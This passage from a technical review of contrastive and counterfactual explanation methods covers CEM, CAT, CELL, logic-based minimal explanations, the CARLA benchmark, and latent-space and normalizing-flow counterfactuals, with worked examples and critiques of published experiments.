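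The prototype can also replace the label term. The method then queries the classifier only once per step, to check whether the label has changed, and doesn't need to estimate its gradient. On digits, 100 steps took 0.53 seconds instead of 54.64. However, the classifier then has much less influence on the explanation, because it only labels the training examples and determines when a candidate succeeds, while the data determine the direction of the search. The search would go in almost the same direction for two classifiers that agree on most labels, even if they relied on different features.

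For categorical features, Van Looveren and Klaise replace MACEM's frequencies with distances between categories. One option compares the model's predictions for each category. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60% of people with a master's degree, 50% with a bachelor's degree and 10% with neither. Adding the differences over both classes (high and low income) gives a distance of 0.2 between the two degrees and 0.8 between a bachelor's degree and no degree. The other option compares how the remaining features are distributed within each category. A scaling step then turns the distances into positions on a line. On US census data, the second option arranged levels of education in a sensible order, which frequencies failed to do. The second option can fail when a category is unrelated to the other features.

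### Replacing words in a text

Words are discrete, so a search over text has to try whole words. *Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) describes CAT, a method that first ranks the words by their importance to the classifier. It then blanks out the important ones and uses BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, to fill the gaps. It also tries inserting and deleting words. It keeps the best candidates and repeats the process if one change isn't enough.

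The distance is the word-level Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. CAT chooses among candidates x by maximising

A(x) − β · N(x) + λ · (highest score of any other class at x − score of t0 at x0) + η · p(x) − ν · distance(x, x0)

Here p(x) is the probability of the text under the language model. A(x) is the largest change in any attribute, and N(x) is the number of attributes that change noticeably. As in CEM-MAF, the attributes are the outputs of separate classifiers. Chemmengath and colleagues trained 42 such classifiers on topics from news headlines and online newsgroups, such as medicine, hockey and cryptography.

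In one example, a classifier labels the headline "New Human Species Discovered" as science and technology. When CAT replaces "Discovered" with "influenza", the label changes to world news, and CAT reports more medicine and less cryptography. The medicine attribute helps explain the change, but the cryptography attribute is puzzling because the original headline has nothing to do with codes. In another example, CAT replaces "chrome" with "rust" and reports the topic of space. Chemmengath and colleagues explain that rust is an important issue in space exploration, but this connection seems weak.

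Unlike CEM-MAF, CAT rewards a change in at least one attribute. This reward makes a topic label likely, but it doesn't show that the classifier used the topic. CAT may choose a word because it changes an attribute, even if another word would have changed the classifier's label just as well.

On 500 texts from each of four datasets, CAT always changed the label. The closest competitor was MICE, which fine-tunes a language model on each dataset before editing. The distances in the table are the number of edits divided by the number of words in the original.

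| Dataset | Label changed, CAT | Label changed, MICE | Distance, CAT | Distance, MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgNews headlines | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| DBpedia | 100% | 81% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Sentence pairs | 100% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.25 |

GYC, an older method tested on simpler classifiers, changed the label in only 42% to 72% of cases. Part of CAT's lead may come from being able to switch the label to any other class, while MICE and GYC require the user to choose the foil. Reaching the nearest class should take fewer edits than reaching a particular one. CAT took about twice as long as MICE per explanation, not counting MICE's fine-tuning.

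Chemmengath and colleagues also ran a user study, which CEM and CEM-MAF had lacked. They asked 75 volunteers with backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics to work out a classifier's label for a headline from an explanation. Participants did better with CAT than with GYC or MICE, although MICE came much closer than GYC. They also rated CAT as easier to understand than GYC, MICE and a version of CAT without attributes.

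But the task was to sort headlines into business, sports, world news, and science and technology, which most people can do without help. The study had no group that saw the headlines alone, so it's unclear how much any of the explanations helped. Headlines the classifier had mislabelled would have been a better test.

### When the output is a passage

A large language model that answers a question doesn't assign a label. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, therefore replace the change of label with a score that compares two answers. CELL looks for the smallest change to a prompt that makes the score reach a chosen threshold:

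minimise distance(x0, x) subject to g(x0, answer to x0, answer to x) ≥ threshold

The user chooses the score g, which defines what "different" means. One version uses a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. A second uses a model that predicts which answer people would find more helpful. A third, for summaries, weights the similarity of the two prompts by 0.2 and the difference between the answers by 0.8.

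In one example, a user asks a model about right-wing conservatism, and the model replies that political trends are complex. Without "right-wing" in the prompt, the model gives an answer that contradicts the first. The explanation is that the model gave its first answer because the prompt contained that word.

CELL splits the prompt into pieces of one or more words, blanks out a piece and uses a language model to fill the gap. The search counts each replacement as one unit of distance. A simple version, m-CELL, tries every piece, keeps the replacement with the highest score and then tries the remaining pieces. For n pieces, this can take n(n + 1)/2 calls to the model. With one-word pieces, that is 210 calls for a 20-word prompt and 80,200 for a 400-word document.

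The printed procedure for m-CELL seems to contain a slip. After the first round, it compares each new answer with the answer to the already altered prompt, so the final answer could contradict an intermediate one and agree with the original. The problem definition compares the final answer with the original answer, which is presumably what Luss and colleagues intended.

The full version of CELL limits the number of calls it makes. It starts from several altered prompts, some new and some from earlier rounds, and tries a few further changes to each. It then keeps the more promising half and explores it more thoroughly. On long news articles, CELL's number of calls levelled off as the documents grew, while m-CELL became so slow that Luss and colleagues limited it to two minutes per explanation.

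They tested both versions on 500 prompts about moral questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with distance measured as word edits divided by the length of the prompt:

| Score | Words per piece | Success, m-CELL | Success, CELL | Distance, m-CELL | Distance, CELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less helpful answer | 1 | 85% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| | 2 | 90% | 95% | 0.19 | 0.21 |
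| | 3 | 88% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 56% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 59% | 71% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| | 3 | 54% | 68% | 0.34 | 0.32 |

These experiments report failures, unlike CEM's, and show that contradictions are much harder to find than less helpful answers. With two-word pieces, a typical successful change affects about a quarter of the prompt, which is a lot for an explanation meant to isolate the cause of an answer.

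Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with directly asking a language model to edit the prompt as little as possible so that the new answer would contradict the old one. The direct request produced a contradiction in 12% to 15% of cases, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. A second language model, used as a judge, also rated CELL's prompts as closer in meaning to the originals somewhat more often. However, the comparison favours CELL because the direct request was tried only once, while CELL could try many changes and pick the best. CELL also selects answers with a contradiction detector, and the final evaluation used a detector of the same kind.

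Randomness may account for some of CELL's success. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.25, CELL's rate of contradiction rose from 75% to 85%, while the rate for the direct request showed no clear trend. A search with many attempts is more likely to find a contradiction that arose by chance, which CELL would then attribute to the changed words. A simple control would have been to send the unchanged prompt to the model just as many times and count how often the answers contradicted the first one.

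## Whether the results are explanations, counterfactuals or adversarial examples (since 2020)

From 2020, researchers outside the group that developed CEM examined what its searches return. Some argued that a pertinent negative (PN) is just a counterfactual, and others that counterfactuals for deep networks are adversarial examples. Researchers in logic worked out what a truly minimal contrastive explanation would be and how hard it is to find one.

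### Pertinent negatives as counterfactuals

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, reduce the search for a PN to the search for a counterfactual. They define a PN as the solution of

minimise ‖δ‖₁ subject to x0 + δ having the label y′

where y′ is a chosen class other than t0. Writing x′ for x0 + δ turns this into the search for the nearest input with label y′ in L1 distance, which is a counterfactual. Any program that finds counterfactuals can therefore find PNs too, and for several simple kinds of model such programs find the exact optimum.

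The argument is correct for this definition, but the definition leaves out CEM's constraint that a pertinent negative (PN) can only add features. Here δ can have either sign, so a "PN" may also remove them. With the constraint, PNs are counterfactuals that only add features, which excludes many counterfactuals. The nearest PN is therefore never closer than the nearest counterfactual, and the two coincide only if the nearest counterfactual only adds features.

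That was the case under the L1 norm in the earlier example with margin x1 − 2·x2 − x3 and input (0.8, 0, 0), where the smallest change was to raise x2 by 0.4. If x1 counted three times as much, the margin would be 3·x1 − 2·x2 − x3 and would start at 2.4. Removing x1 completely would bring it to 0 with a change of 0.8. Using only additions would require raising x2 to 1 and x3 to 0.4, a total change of 1.4.

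Adding the constraint back to the counterfactual program is easy, and the solution is then a PN. If every base value is 0, the constraint is that no δᵢ may be negative. For a linear classifier, the result is still a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

The constraint also prevents the same feature from appearing in both halves of a contrastive explanation. In Artelt and Hammer's example, a bank rejects a loan application because the applicant repaid the last loan late, has a second credit card and earns too little. The late repayment and the card are the pertinent positive (PP), and the missing income is the pertinent negative (PN). Without the constraint, the search for a PN could also return "cancel the second card", which would put the card in both halves. This separation is only useful when the base values mean absence. For a table with arbitrary base values, dropping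 the constraint and calling the result a counterfactual loses little.

Artelt and Hammer also object that CEM requires choosing several weights, that its results may be sensitive to them, and that it offers no theoretical guarantees. Their method for PPs has no such weights. It first minimises ‖x′‖₁ to look for the sparsest input that keeps the label. It then keeps the zero features at zero and moves the others as close to their original values as possible without changing the label. In the earlier example, CEM's PP at κ = 0.2 kept only 0.2 of the original 0.8 in x1. The second step would restore the full 0.8, which is easier to interpret as "this feature was enough".

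As printed, however, the first step uses only the label of x0, so it gives the same result for every input in a class. Suppose the margin is x1 + 2·x2, the input is (0.8, 0) and the label requires a margin of at least 0.2. The first step returns (0, 0.1), and the second can't correct this because it holds x1 at zero, so the PP consists of a feature that the input doesn't have. Keeping each feature between its base value and its original value, as CEM does, would solve the problem, and Artelt and Hammer point out that their programs can include such limits.

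### Minimal explanations in logic

Logic-based work defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features rather than a changed input. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a subset-minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the label while the other features stay fixed. Subset-minimal means that no smaller set inside the set has the same property. The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a sufficient reason, a subset-minimal set of features whose original values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take.

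Their example is a classifier that grades students. Each mark runs from 0 to 10, and the final score is

max(0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework, project)

A score of 9 or more earns an A. One student has 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project, which gives 9.5 and an A. A 0 in the quiz would lower the score to 6.5 and the grade to C, and a 0 in the exam would lower them to 3.5 and E. A 0 for homework would leave the score at 9, still an A, and a project could only raise it. The contrastive explanations are therefore {quiz} and {exam}, and the only sufficient reason is {quiz, exam}.

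The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of each set in a collection, and it is minimal if no member can be dropped. Fixing the features in a sufficient reason guarantees the label, so a sufficient reason must include a feature from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, changing the features in that explanation could alter the label.

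CEM's pertinent positives are weaker than sufficient reasons, because a pertinent positive only has to keep the label when every other feature is blank. For the input (0.8, 0, 0) with margin x1 − 2·x2 − x3, the pertinent positive is some amount of x1. But x1 = 0.8 doesn't guarantee the label, since raising x2 to 1 would change it. The sufficient reason is {x2, x3}, the two features that the input lacks, because when both are 0 the margin can't fall below zero whatever x1 is.

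*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) criticizes explanation methods without formal guarantees because their explanations can be consistent with different predictions, such as both a declined and an approved loan application. A PP can have this flaw, as x1 does here, but a PN can't, because the search has checked that this specific change to this specific input changes the label.

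### How hard it is to find a minimal set

For a monotonic classifier, raising a feature never lowers the predicted class. Marques-Silva and colleagues use this to find a contrastive explanation with about two predictions per feature. For the student, their algorithm starts with the lowest possible marks, which earn an F, and the highest, which earn an A. It then goes through the features and sets each one to the student's real mark in both copies:

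1. With the quiz at 10, the copies still get different grades (E and A), so the quiz stays fixed.
2. With the exam also at 10, both copies get an A. The exam must therefore be free to change, and the algorithm puts it in the explanation.
3. With the homework and then the project at their real values, the grades still differ, so both stay fixed.

The answer is {exam}. Starting with the exam would have produced {quiz}. Each step needs only two predictions because every other combination of marks lies between the two copies, and its grade lies between theirs.

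Finding the smallest set is harder. A subset-minimal set has no unnecessary member, but a different set might be smaller. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, consider whether changing at most k features can alter a label. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. The corresponding problem for sufficient reasons is harder still, because even checking an answer means confirming that no combination of values for the other features changes the label.

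El Harzli and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete for monotonic networks whose units are step functions. They show that a fast method for it would also solve set cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete, which asks how to cover a list of items with as few given sets as possible. To do this, they turn any set cover problem into a network in which each feature stands for a set and each hidden unit for an item. A unit switches on when at least one feature that covers it is on, and the label changes when all the units are on. Suppose there are four items and the features cover these:

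| Feature | Items covered |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 |
| b | 3, 4 |
| c | 1, 3 |
| d | 2 |
| e | 4 |

Switching on c, d and e changes the label, and none of the three can be left out, but switching on just a and b also changes it. The input in the proof has every feature at 0, so every change is an addition. Restricting PNs to additions therefore doesn't make it any easier to find one with the fewest features.

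They also claim that a greedy algorithm finds the smallest set quickly if the network is monotonic and its units are continuous, as they are in most practical networks. This claim seems to be wrong, for a reason the paper doesn't mention. Their conditions allow a ramp, which is 0 for negative inputs, rises linearly to 1 and then stays flat. On whole numbers, a ramp gives the same outputs as the step functions in the hidden layer of the hardness proof, and the final classification can compute the rest. A network of ramps can therefore encode set cover too.

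A small monotonic network shows how a greedy search fails. Let the score be

max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.4·x3 + 0.3·x4

with every feature at 0 and a change of label at 0.9. Raising x1 or x2 alone has no effect, so a greedy search raises x3 and x4 first, reaches 0.7 and ends up changing all four features. Changing x1 and x2 would have been enough. The proof depends on a ranking of the features that stays the same throughout the search, but here the effect of x1 depends on x2. The result for subset-minimal sets is unaffected.

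CEM doesn't guarantee that its PNs are minimal, and here it would find none, because the gradient for x1 and x2 is zero at the starting point and x3 and x4 can't reach 0.9 by themselves. When CEM does find a PN, one could improve it with little computation by restoring the changed features one by one and keeping each restoration that leaves the label changed. No remaining change could then be undone on its own without bringing back the original label, although other values might still change the label with fewer features.

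Exact answers are practical for some models. REASONX, a tool by State and colleagues, writes each path through a decision tree as a set of linear inequalities and passes them to a solver. It also works when the input is only partly specified. In their example, a tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room temperature plus the heat from a heater lies between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater's contribution is left open, the contrastive answer is that the water is not liquid when the heater adds 10 degrees or less, or 110 or more. If the tree only imitates another classifier, the answer is still exact for the tree, but its accuracy for the classifier depends on how closely the tree imitates it.

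None of these definitions requires the changed input to be realistic. Changing a minimal set of pixels in a photograph to alter its label could easily produce an adversarial example.

### The charge that counterfactuals are adversarial examples

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples "formally equivalent". They see an apparent paradox in this, because people find counterfactual explanations informative but adversarial examples baffling.

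A linear model shows how close the two are. Suppose the score is w·x and must rise by Δ to change the label. In L2 distance, the nearest adversarial example is

x0 + Δ · w / ‖w‖²

Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual objective, with squared L2 distance and a fixed weight λ on the prediction, gives

x0 + λΔ · w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

The attack and the counterfactual both move the input in the direction of w, but by different distances. With ‖w‖ = 2 and Δ = 1, the attack moves it by 0.5. The counterfactual moves it by 0.4 at λ = 1 and by 0.49 at λ = 10, so the gap closes as λ rises. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) analyze popular methods in this way in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They identify conditions under which counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, derive upper bounds on the distance between the methods' solutions,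 and check the bounds on several real datasets.

The replies accept that counterfactuals and adversarial examples share the same mathematics, but distinguish them by other properties. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in their relationship to the true label and in how close they must be to the original input. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. An attacker can use any image that fools the classifier without attracting attention, even if a closer one exists. In an explanation, an unnecessary change is a fault because it suggests that an irrelevant feature mattered.

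CEM has produced both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, judged by the true-label test. It added a line to a handwritten 3 and the classifier's label changed to 5, which a person would agree with. It also changed a sneaker's label to sandal by altering a few grey pixels, though a person would still see a sneaker. The same algorithm produced both results, so "adversarial" describes a result rather than a method. CEM can't distinguish the two because it has no access to the true label of the changed input. The test may be impossible to apply to a loan application, since nobody can observe whether an imaginary applicant would have repaid.

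Browne and Swift answer the paradox with semantics, that is, what the changed features stand for. A person understands "a higher income" because the column has a meaning, but a single pixel has none. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret the hidden layers. CEM-MAF's attribute functions make its explanations readable by supplying meaningful terms, but they are separate classifiers and don't show what the hidden layers of the explained network represent.

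A third reply is that counterfactuals can be required to be realistic. Artelt and Hammer cite a method that guarantees a minimum likelihood for each counterfactual, which they see as a way to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. This excludes images that look like noise, but still allows a realistic picture of a sneaker that the network misclassifies as a sandal.

### Latent-space attacks as explanations

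Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, adopt the attack openly and change only where it takes place. Their method encodes the image as a latent code z and repeats one step:

z ← z + η · (gradient of the classifier's score with respect to z)

Here η is the step size. After each step, the generator turns z back into an image, and the search stops when the score reaches its target. The method has no penalty for distance from the original, so the result stays near it only because the search starts there and stops early.

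They give two reasons for leaving pixel space. Changes made there can be invisible, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 200,000 values, so editing them blindly rarely produces a meaningful change. Penalising the number of changed pixels makes some explanations even harder to find. If the classifier reacts to the lighting, the right counterfactual changes nearly every pixel, so a sparse search such as CEM's can't find it.

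Goldwasser and Hooker trained a classifier on handwritten digits for a single pass through the data so that it would make enough errors to study, though it was still right 97% of the time. It labelled one 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the label became 6. This counterfactual is the opposite of an adversarial example because the change corrects an error. In other cases, the search turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending its left prong, and a 0 into an 8 by squeezing the middle and adding a bar.

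To describe a change in words, the method uses a predictor trained for each labelled attribute, such as glasses or lipstick. The importance of an attribute is its predicted value after the change minus its value before, divided by the attribute's range. Unlike CEM-MAF, the method uses the attributes only after the search, so they can't influence the result. But like CEM-MAF, it can name the wrong cause, since an added smile could show up as higher cheekbones.

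Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with a wide range of others, because they aimed for ease of use rather than the best counterfactuals. Their method has no distance penalty, so users don't have to choose a weight for it, which is hard to do. But without the penalty, the method can't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, because the path of steepest ascent may curve and first reach the target at a point that isn't the nearest.

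Encoding an image and rebuilding it also changes it slightly, which can alter its label before the search begins. In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues measured how often the label stayed the same. Their autoencoder for drawings of flowers preserved the label for 74% of test images, and for 90% after they selected the version that best preserved the classifier's output. For faces, the figure was 91%. A latent-space method would have to discard the remaining images or explain a label that the original did not have.

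### A test with a known answer

Vlassopoulos and colleagues built their flower images to test explanations against a known rule, which neither CEM nor CEM-MAF had faced. Five numbers determine each flower: the length and width of the petals, the length and width of the sepals, and a colour between red and magenta. A flower belongs to class A if

0.33 · (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5

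and 0.33 · (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

A network trained on 4,000 of these images classified 98.75% of the test images correctly, so its decision boundary must be close to the true one. A good explanation should therefore point across one of the rule's two boundaries.

Their own method, DBA, takes nearby training examples from the other class and draws a line to each in latent space. It repeatedly halves each line to find the point where the label changes. DBA keeps the closest such point, samples around it and fits a linear model to the attributes there. The researchers compared this with CEM-MAF's PNs, with a variant of LIME that uses the same attributes, and with a single linear model for all flowers. They used 50 flowers and 30 celebrity faces, all of which kept their label after encoding. For the faces, the classifier separated smiling women from everyone else.

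Latent distance is how far one must move along the explanation's direction before the label changes. Cosine similarity compares the explanation's direction with that of the true rule, and is 1 when they point the same way.

| Method | Latent distance, flowers | Similarity to nearest boundary | Similarity to better-matching boundary | Latent distance, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 0.6 | 0.858 | 0.925 | 2.0 |
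| LIME variant | 1.0 | 0.570 | 0.719 | 2.1 |
| CEM-MAF | 1.0 | 0.458 | 0.640 | 2.7 |
| Single linear model | 1.8 | 0.403 | 0.454 | not tested |

CEM-MAF did worse than the LIME variant on the rule and on the faces. On the flowers, it did only slightly better than a model that ignores the individual flower, as measured by the nearest boundary. Vlassopoulos and colleagues write that CEM-MAF "disqualifies itself" on the faces because on average it got the influence of the attribute "male" wrong.

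The comparison favours DBA partly because DBA looks for the nearest boundary, which is what the test measures, while CEM-MAF must also weigh pixel distance and attributes. The test also disadvantages true PNs, which may add things but not remove them. Many flowers are in class B because their petals are too large or their colour value is too high. The nearest way into class A is then to reduce something, so even a correct PN would score badly on such flowers.

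The settings are a further problem. Vlassopoulos and colleagues set κ to 5, as Luss and colleagues had in 2020, but they define the margin as the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. No image can reach a margin of 5, so the classification loss never becomes flat. With that loss weighted 2,500 for flowers and 500 for faces, the search keeps pushing towards certainty instead of stopping at a small change. Vlassopoulos and colleagues also gave the two attribute terms equal weights of 100. As the algebra for CEM-MAF showed, those terms then penalise adding a concept but not removing one. The poor results therefore apply to CEM-MAF as configured here, and a version with a working κ might do better.

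They found choosing the weights "non-trivial" and computationally demanding, and noted that the search doesn't always return the same solution because the objective isn't convex. To save time, they skipped the automatic search for c and used one value for each experiment, the smallest that worked for every image. All 30 faces then had a PN. If experienced researchers can follow the published advice and still choose an unreachable κ, other users probably will too.

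### CEM in the CARLA benchmark

*CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 counterfactual methods on tabular data. Its datasets included Adult, which uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and Give Me Some Credit, which covers 150,000 borrowers and whether they run into financial distress. For each person with an unfavourable prediction, every method had to find a change that made it favourable. *CARLA* describes CEM only as a search for counterfactuals that require small changes, so the benchmark tests CEM's objective rather than the idea of a pertinent negative. The benchmark included CEM with and without a VAE as the realism term.

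The table gives results for a neural network, including those of Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once. "Similar neighbours" is the share of the five nearest people in the data who get the same favourable prediction as the counterfactual. To count unnecessary changes, the researchers restored one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction stayed favourable. The last column counts changes to features that should stay fixed (age, sex and race in Adult, and only age in the credit data).

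| Dataset | Method | Success | Similar neighbours | Unnecessary changes | Fixed features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CEM | 100% | 0.26 | 3.96 | 0.66 |
| | CEM with VAE | 100% | 0.12 | 9.68 | 1.82 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| | Wachter | 50% | 0.23 | 4.45 | 0.83 |
| Credit | CEM | 100% | 0.95 | 5.46 | 0.65 |
| | CEM with VAE | 100% | 1.00 | 8.40 | 0.66 |
| | DiCE | 100% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
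| | Wachter | 100% | 0.58 | 6.56 | 0.71 |

CEM's search reliably finds small changes on tabular data. Its success rate in this benchmark is more meaningful than the 100% its developers reported, because the benchmark was designed to count failures. CEM also had the lowest L1 cost among the methods that treat features as independent, and it needed only about a second per person.

Although the changes are small, many of them are unnecessary. In the credit data, about five of the 11 features changed without needing to, compared with an average of less than one for DiCE. The count somewhat overstates the problem, because a counterfactual that goes past the boundary can keep its new label when some changes are undone. If three changes each contribute 0.3 and the label needs only 0.5, any one of them can be undone but not two, yet all three count as unnecessary. Even so, an applicant would get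 a long list of small adjustments.

The similar-neighbours value of 0.26 for Adult is about what we would expect from five people chosen at random, because only 24% of people in that dataset have a high income. CEM's counterfactuals received a favourable prediction, but most of the real people around them did not. Like adversarial examples, the counterfactuals seem to sit in small pockets where the classifier's output is unusual. The high values for the credit data are less impressive than they look, because 93% of borrowers there belong to the favourable class.

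The VAE, which was meant to make the results more realistic, did not do so consistently. On Adult, it cut the share of similar neighbours from 0.26 to 0.12 for the neural network but raised it from 0.20 to 0.43 for logistic regression. In both cases it more than doubled the number of unnecessary changes. It also made the advice harder to follow. For the neural network, the average counterfactual changed nearly two of the three features that a person can't or shouldn't have to change, and CEM has no setting to hold them fixed.

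## Normalizing flows and exact densities (since 2021)

Since 2021, several groups have used normalizing flows to find counterfactuals, because a flow gives every input an exact latent code and an exact density. Some methods search the latent codes, while others search the inputs and use the flow to check how probable each candidate is.

### Exact inversion and exact density

A flow is an invertible function g that turns a latent code z into an input x = g(z). The codes follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal, in which values near zero are the most likely. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any input:

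q(x) = q_Z(g⁻¹(x)) · |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first factor is the density of the code, and the second corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around it. If g squeezes a region of codes to a tenth of its volume, the density there is ten times higher, because the same probability fills less space.

A flow needs layers that are easy to invert and whose stretching is easy to compute. RealNVP, a widely used design, leaves some features alone and rescales and shifts the rest. With two features, one layer could be

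x1 = z1

x2 = z2 · exp(s(z1)) + t(z1)

where s and t are neural networks. To invert the layer, one computes s and t from x1, which equals z1, subtracts t from x2 and divides by exp(s). The networks s and t never have to run backwards. The layer stretches space by exp(s), so it lowers the log density by s. The next layer can swap the roles of the two features. Training adjusts all the layers to maximise the average log density of the training examples. (Flow matching trains a continuous kind of flow in a different way.)

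A search with a flow starts from an exact copy of the original x0, because decoding the code of x0 gives back x0. GANs and autoencoders don't guarantee this. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, explain that a GAN user first has to look for a code whose image resembles the original, for example by comparing the activations the two images produce in another network. There may be no such code, or several. An autoencoder supplies a code directly, but it inverts exactly only if its training is perfect and its code has as many numbers as the data manifold has dimensions. An inexact copy can have a different label before the search begins, as some of Vlassopoulos and colleagues' flower drawings did.

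Normalizing flows need a lot of memory because an invertible function can't discard any information. The code and every layer must be as large as the input, which means 196,608 numbers per layer for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

### How a latent step moves the input

Searching among codes changes the direction in which the input moves. Let J be the Jacobian of g, the matrix that gives the rate at which each feature of x changes with each entry of z. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin with respect to the code is Jᵀ·∇m, where ∇m is the gradient with respect to the input. A downhill step of size η therefore changes the code by −η·Jᵀ·∇m, and multiplying by J gives the approximate change in the input:

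Δx ≈ −η · J·Jᵀ · ∇m

A step taken directly in input space would be −η·∇m, so the latent step differs only by the factor J·Jᵀ. If g is linear, with x = A·z + b, and the codes are standard normal, then J is A, and A·Aᵀ is the covariance matrix of the inputs that the flow generates. The latent step multiplies the gradient by this covariance, so it moves the input much more readily in directions where the data vary a lot than in directions where they hardly vary.

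Suppose a flow maps z to x = (z1, 0.1·z2), so the second feature varies a tenth as much as the first. If the margin is x1 + 2·x2, the input gradient is (1, 2). Multiplying it by J·Jᵀ, where J is the flow's Jacobian, gives (1, 0.02), so the second feature goes from more important than the first to almost irrelevant.

| | End point | Input distance | Latent distance | Log density (up to a constant) |
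|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shortest change in input space | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.45 | 4.0 | −8.3 |
| Shortest change in latent space | (0.04, −0.02) | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

Both changes bring the margin to zero. The first is less than half as long as the second, but it moves the second feature to four standard deviations from its mean. It is the two-feature version of an adversarial example, a small change in a direction in which real data don't vary. The second change is longer but ends at a very ordinary input.

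The second change is also less informative about the classifier. The classifier weights x2 twice as heavily as x1, yet the latent change is almost entirely in x1. The weight of x2 would have to exceed 10 before the search moved z2 more than z1. A latent counterfactual therefore reflects the spread of the data as well as the classifier, and a reader can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

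Searching among latent codes doesn't guarantee a probable result either. If another class has to lead by κ = 5 in this example, the shortest latent change ends at z = (−4.8, −1.2), with a log density of −12. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) makes the related objection, mainly about VAEs, that plain gradient steps in latent space can leave the data manifold, where the generative model has to extrapolate. It proposes measuring path length so that regions where the VAE is uncertain count as longer, which makes the search avoid them where possible.

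A further weakness of latent distance is that the density formula does not determine it. Rotating each code around zero by an angle that depends on its distance from zero preserves the code's length and does not stretch areas, so the codes still follow a standard normal distribution. A flow that includes this twist gives every input the same density as before, but the distances between codes differ, so the nearest counterfactual may differ too. Training optimizes only density, so it does not favor either flow.

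### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

*Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021), a workshop paper, proposed this kind of latent search, and the longer 2022 paper developed it. A diffeomorphism is an invertible map that is smooth in both directions, and a flow is one by construction. The method computes the input's latent code, then repeatedly changes the code to raise the probability of a target class until it passes a chosen level. The user picks the target class, which serves as the foil. Like Goldwasser and Hooker's later method, this one does not penalize distance.

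Dombrowski and colleagues assume that the data fill a thin layer around a surface of much lower dimension. They show that J·Jᵀ then shrinks the part of the gradient that points out of the layer, and that a well-trained flow produces almost only inputs inside it. In the two-feature example, x2 is the thin direction. With a spread of 0.1, its part of the gradient shrinks to a hundredth, and with a spread of 0.05 it would shrink to a four-hundredth. This explains why the search produces visible changes rather than noise. However, the guarantee depends on how well the flow has learned the data, and the result may not be the nearest counterfactual.

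In one example from the CelebA faces, a classifier labels a person as not blond. An ordinary search on the pixels and a search on the codes both raise the probability of "blond" to about 99%. The pixel search adds what looks like unstructured noise, while the code search makes a change that a person would recognise.

Over many faces, the counterfactuals and adversarial examples had indistinguishable histograms of pixel distance from the originals, but the adversarial examples were farther away in latent distance. This fits the theory, but it is a weak test because the search that produced the counterfactuals moved through that same latent space. A more independent test used simple classifiers that had played no part in the search. The counterfactuals tended to change those classifiers' labels too, while the adversarial examples didn't.

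Transfer to other classifiers is good evidence that a change is real. But it is an imperfect test of an explanation, because a counterfactual that reveals something only the explained network relies on will not transfer.

Because flows need a lot of memory, Dombrowski and colleagues also offer an approximate version for larger images that uses an autoencoder or a GAN. This version loses exact inversion, which is one of the main reasons to use a flow.

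### Moving from one class mean to another

*ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) avoids the search by using a flow as the classifier. The flow's codes form one normal distribution per class, all with the same spread but different means. The stretching factor in the density is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes. If the classes are equally common, the predicted class is the one whose mean is closest to the code.

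To move an input from class p to class q, ECINN averages the codes of all training images that the classifier puts in each class. It adds a multiple of the difference to the input's code and inverts the result:

x′ = g(g⁻¹(x0) + α · (mean code of q − mean code of p))

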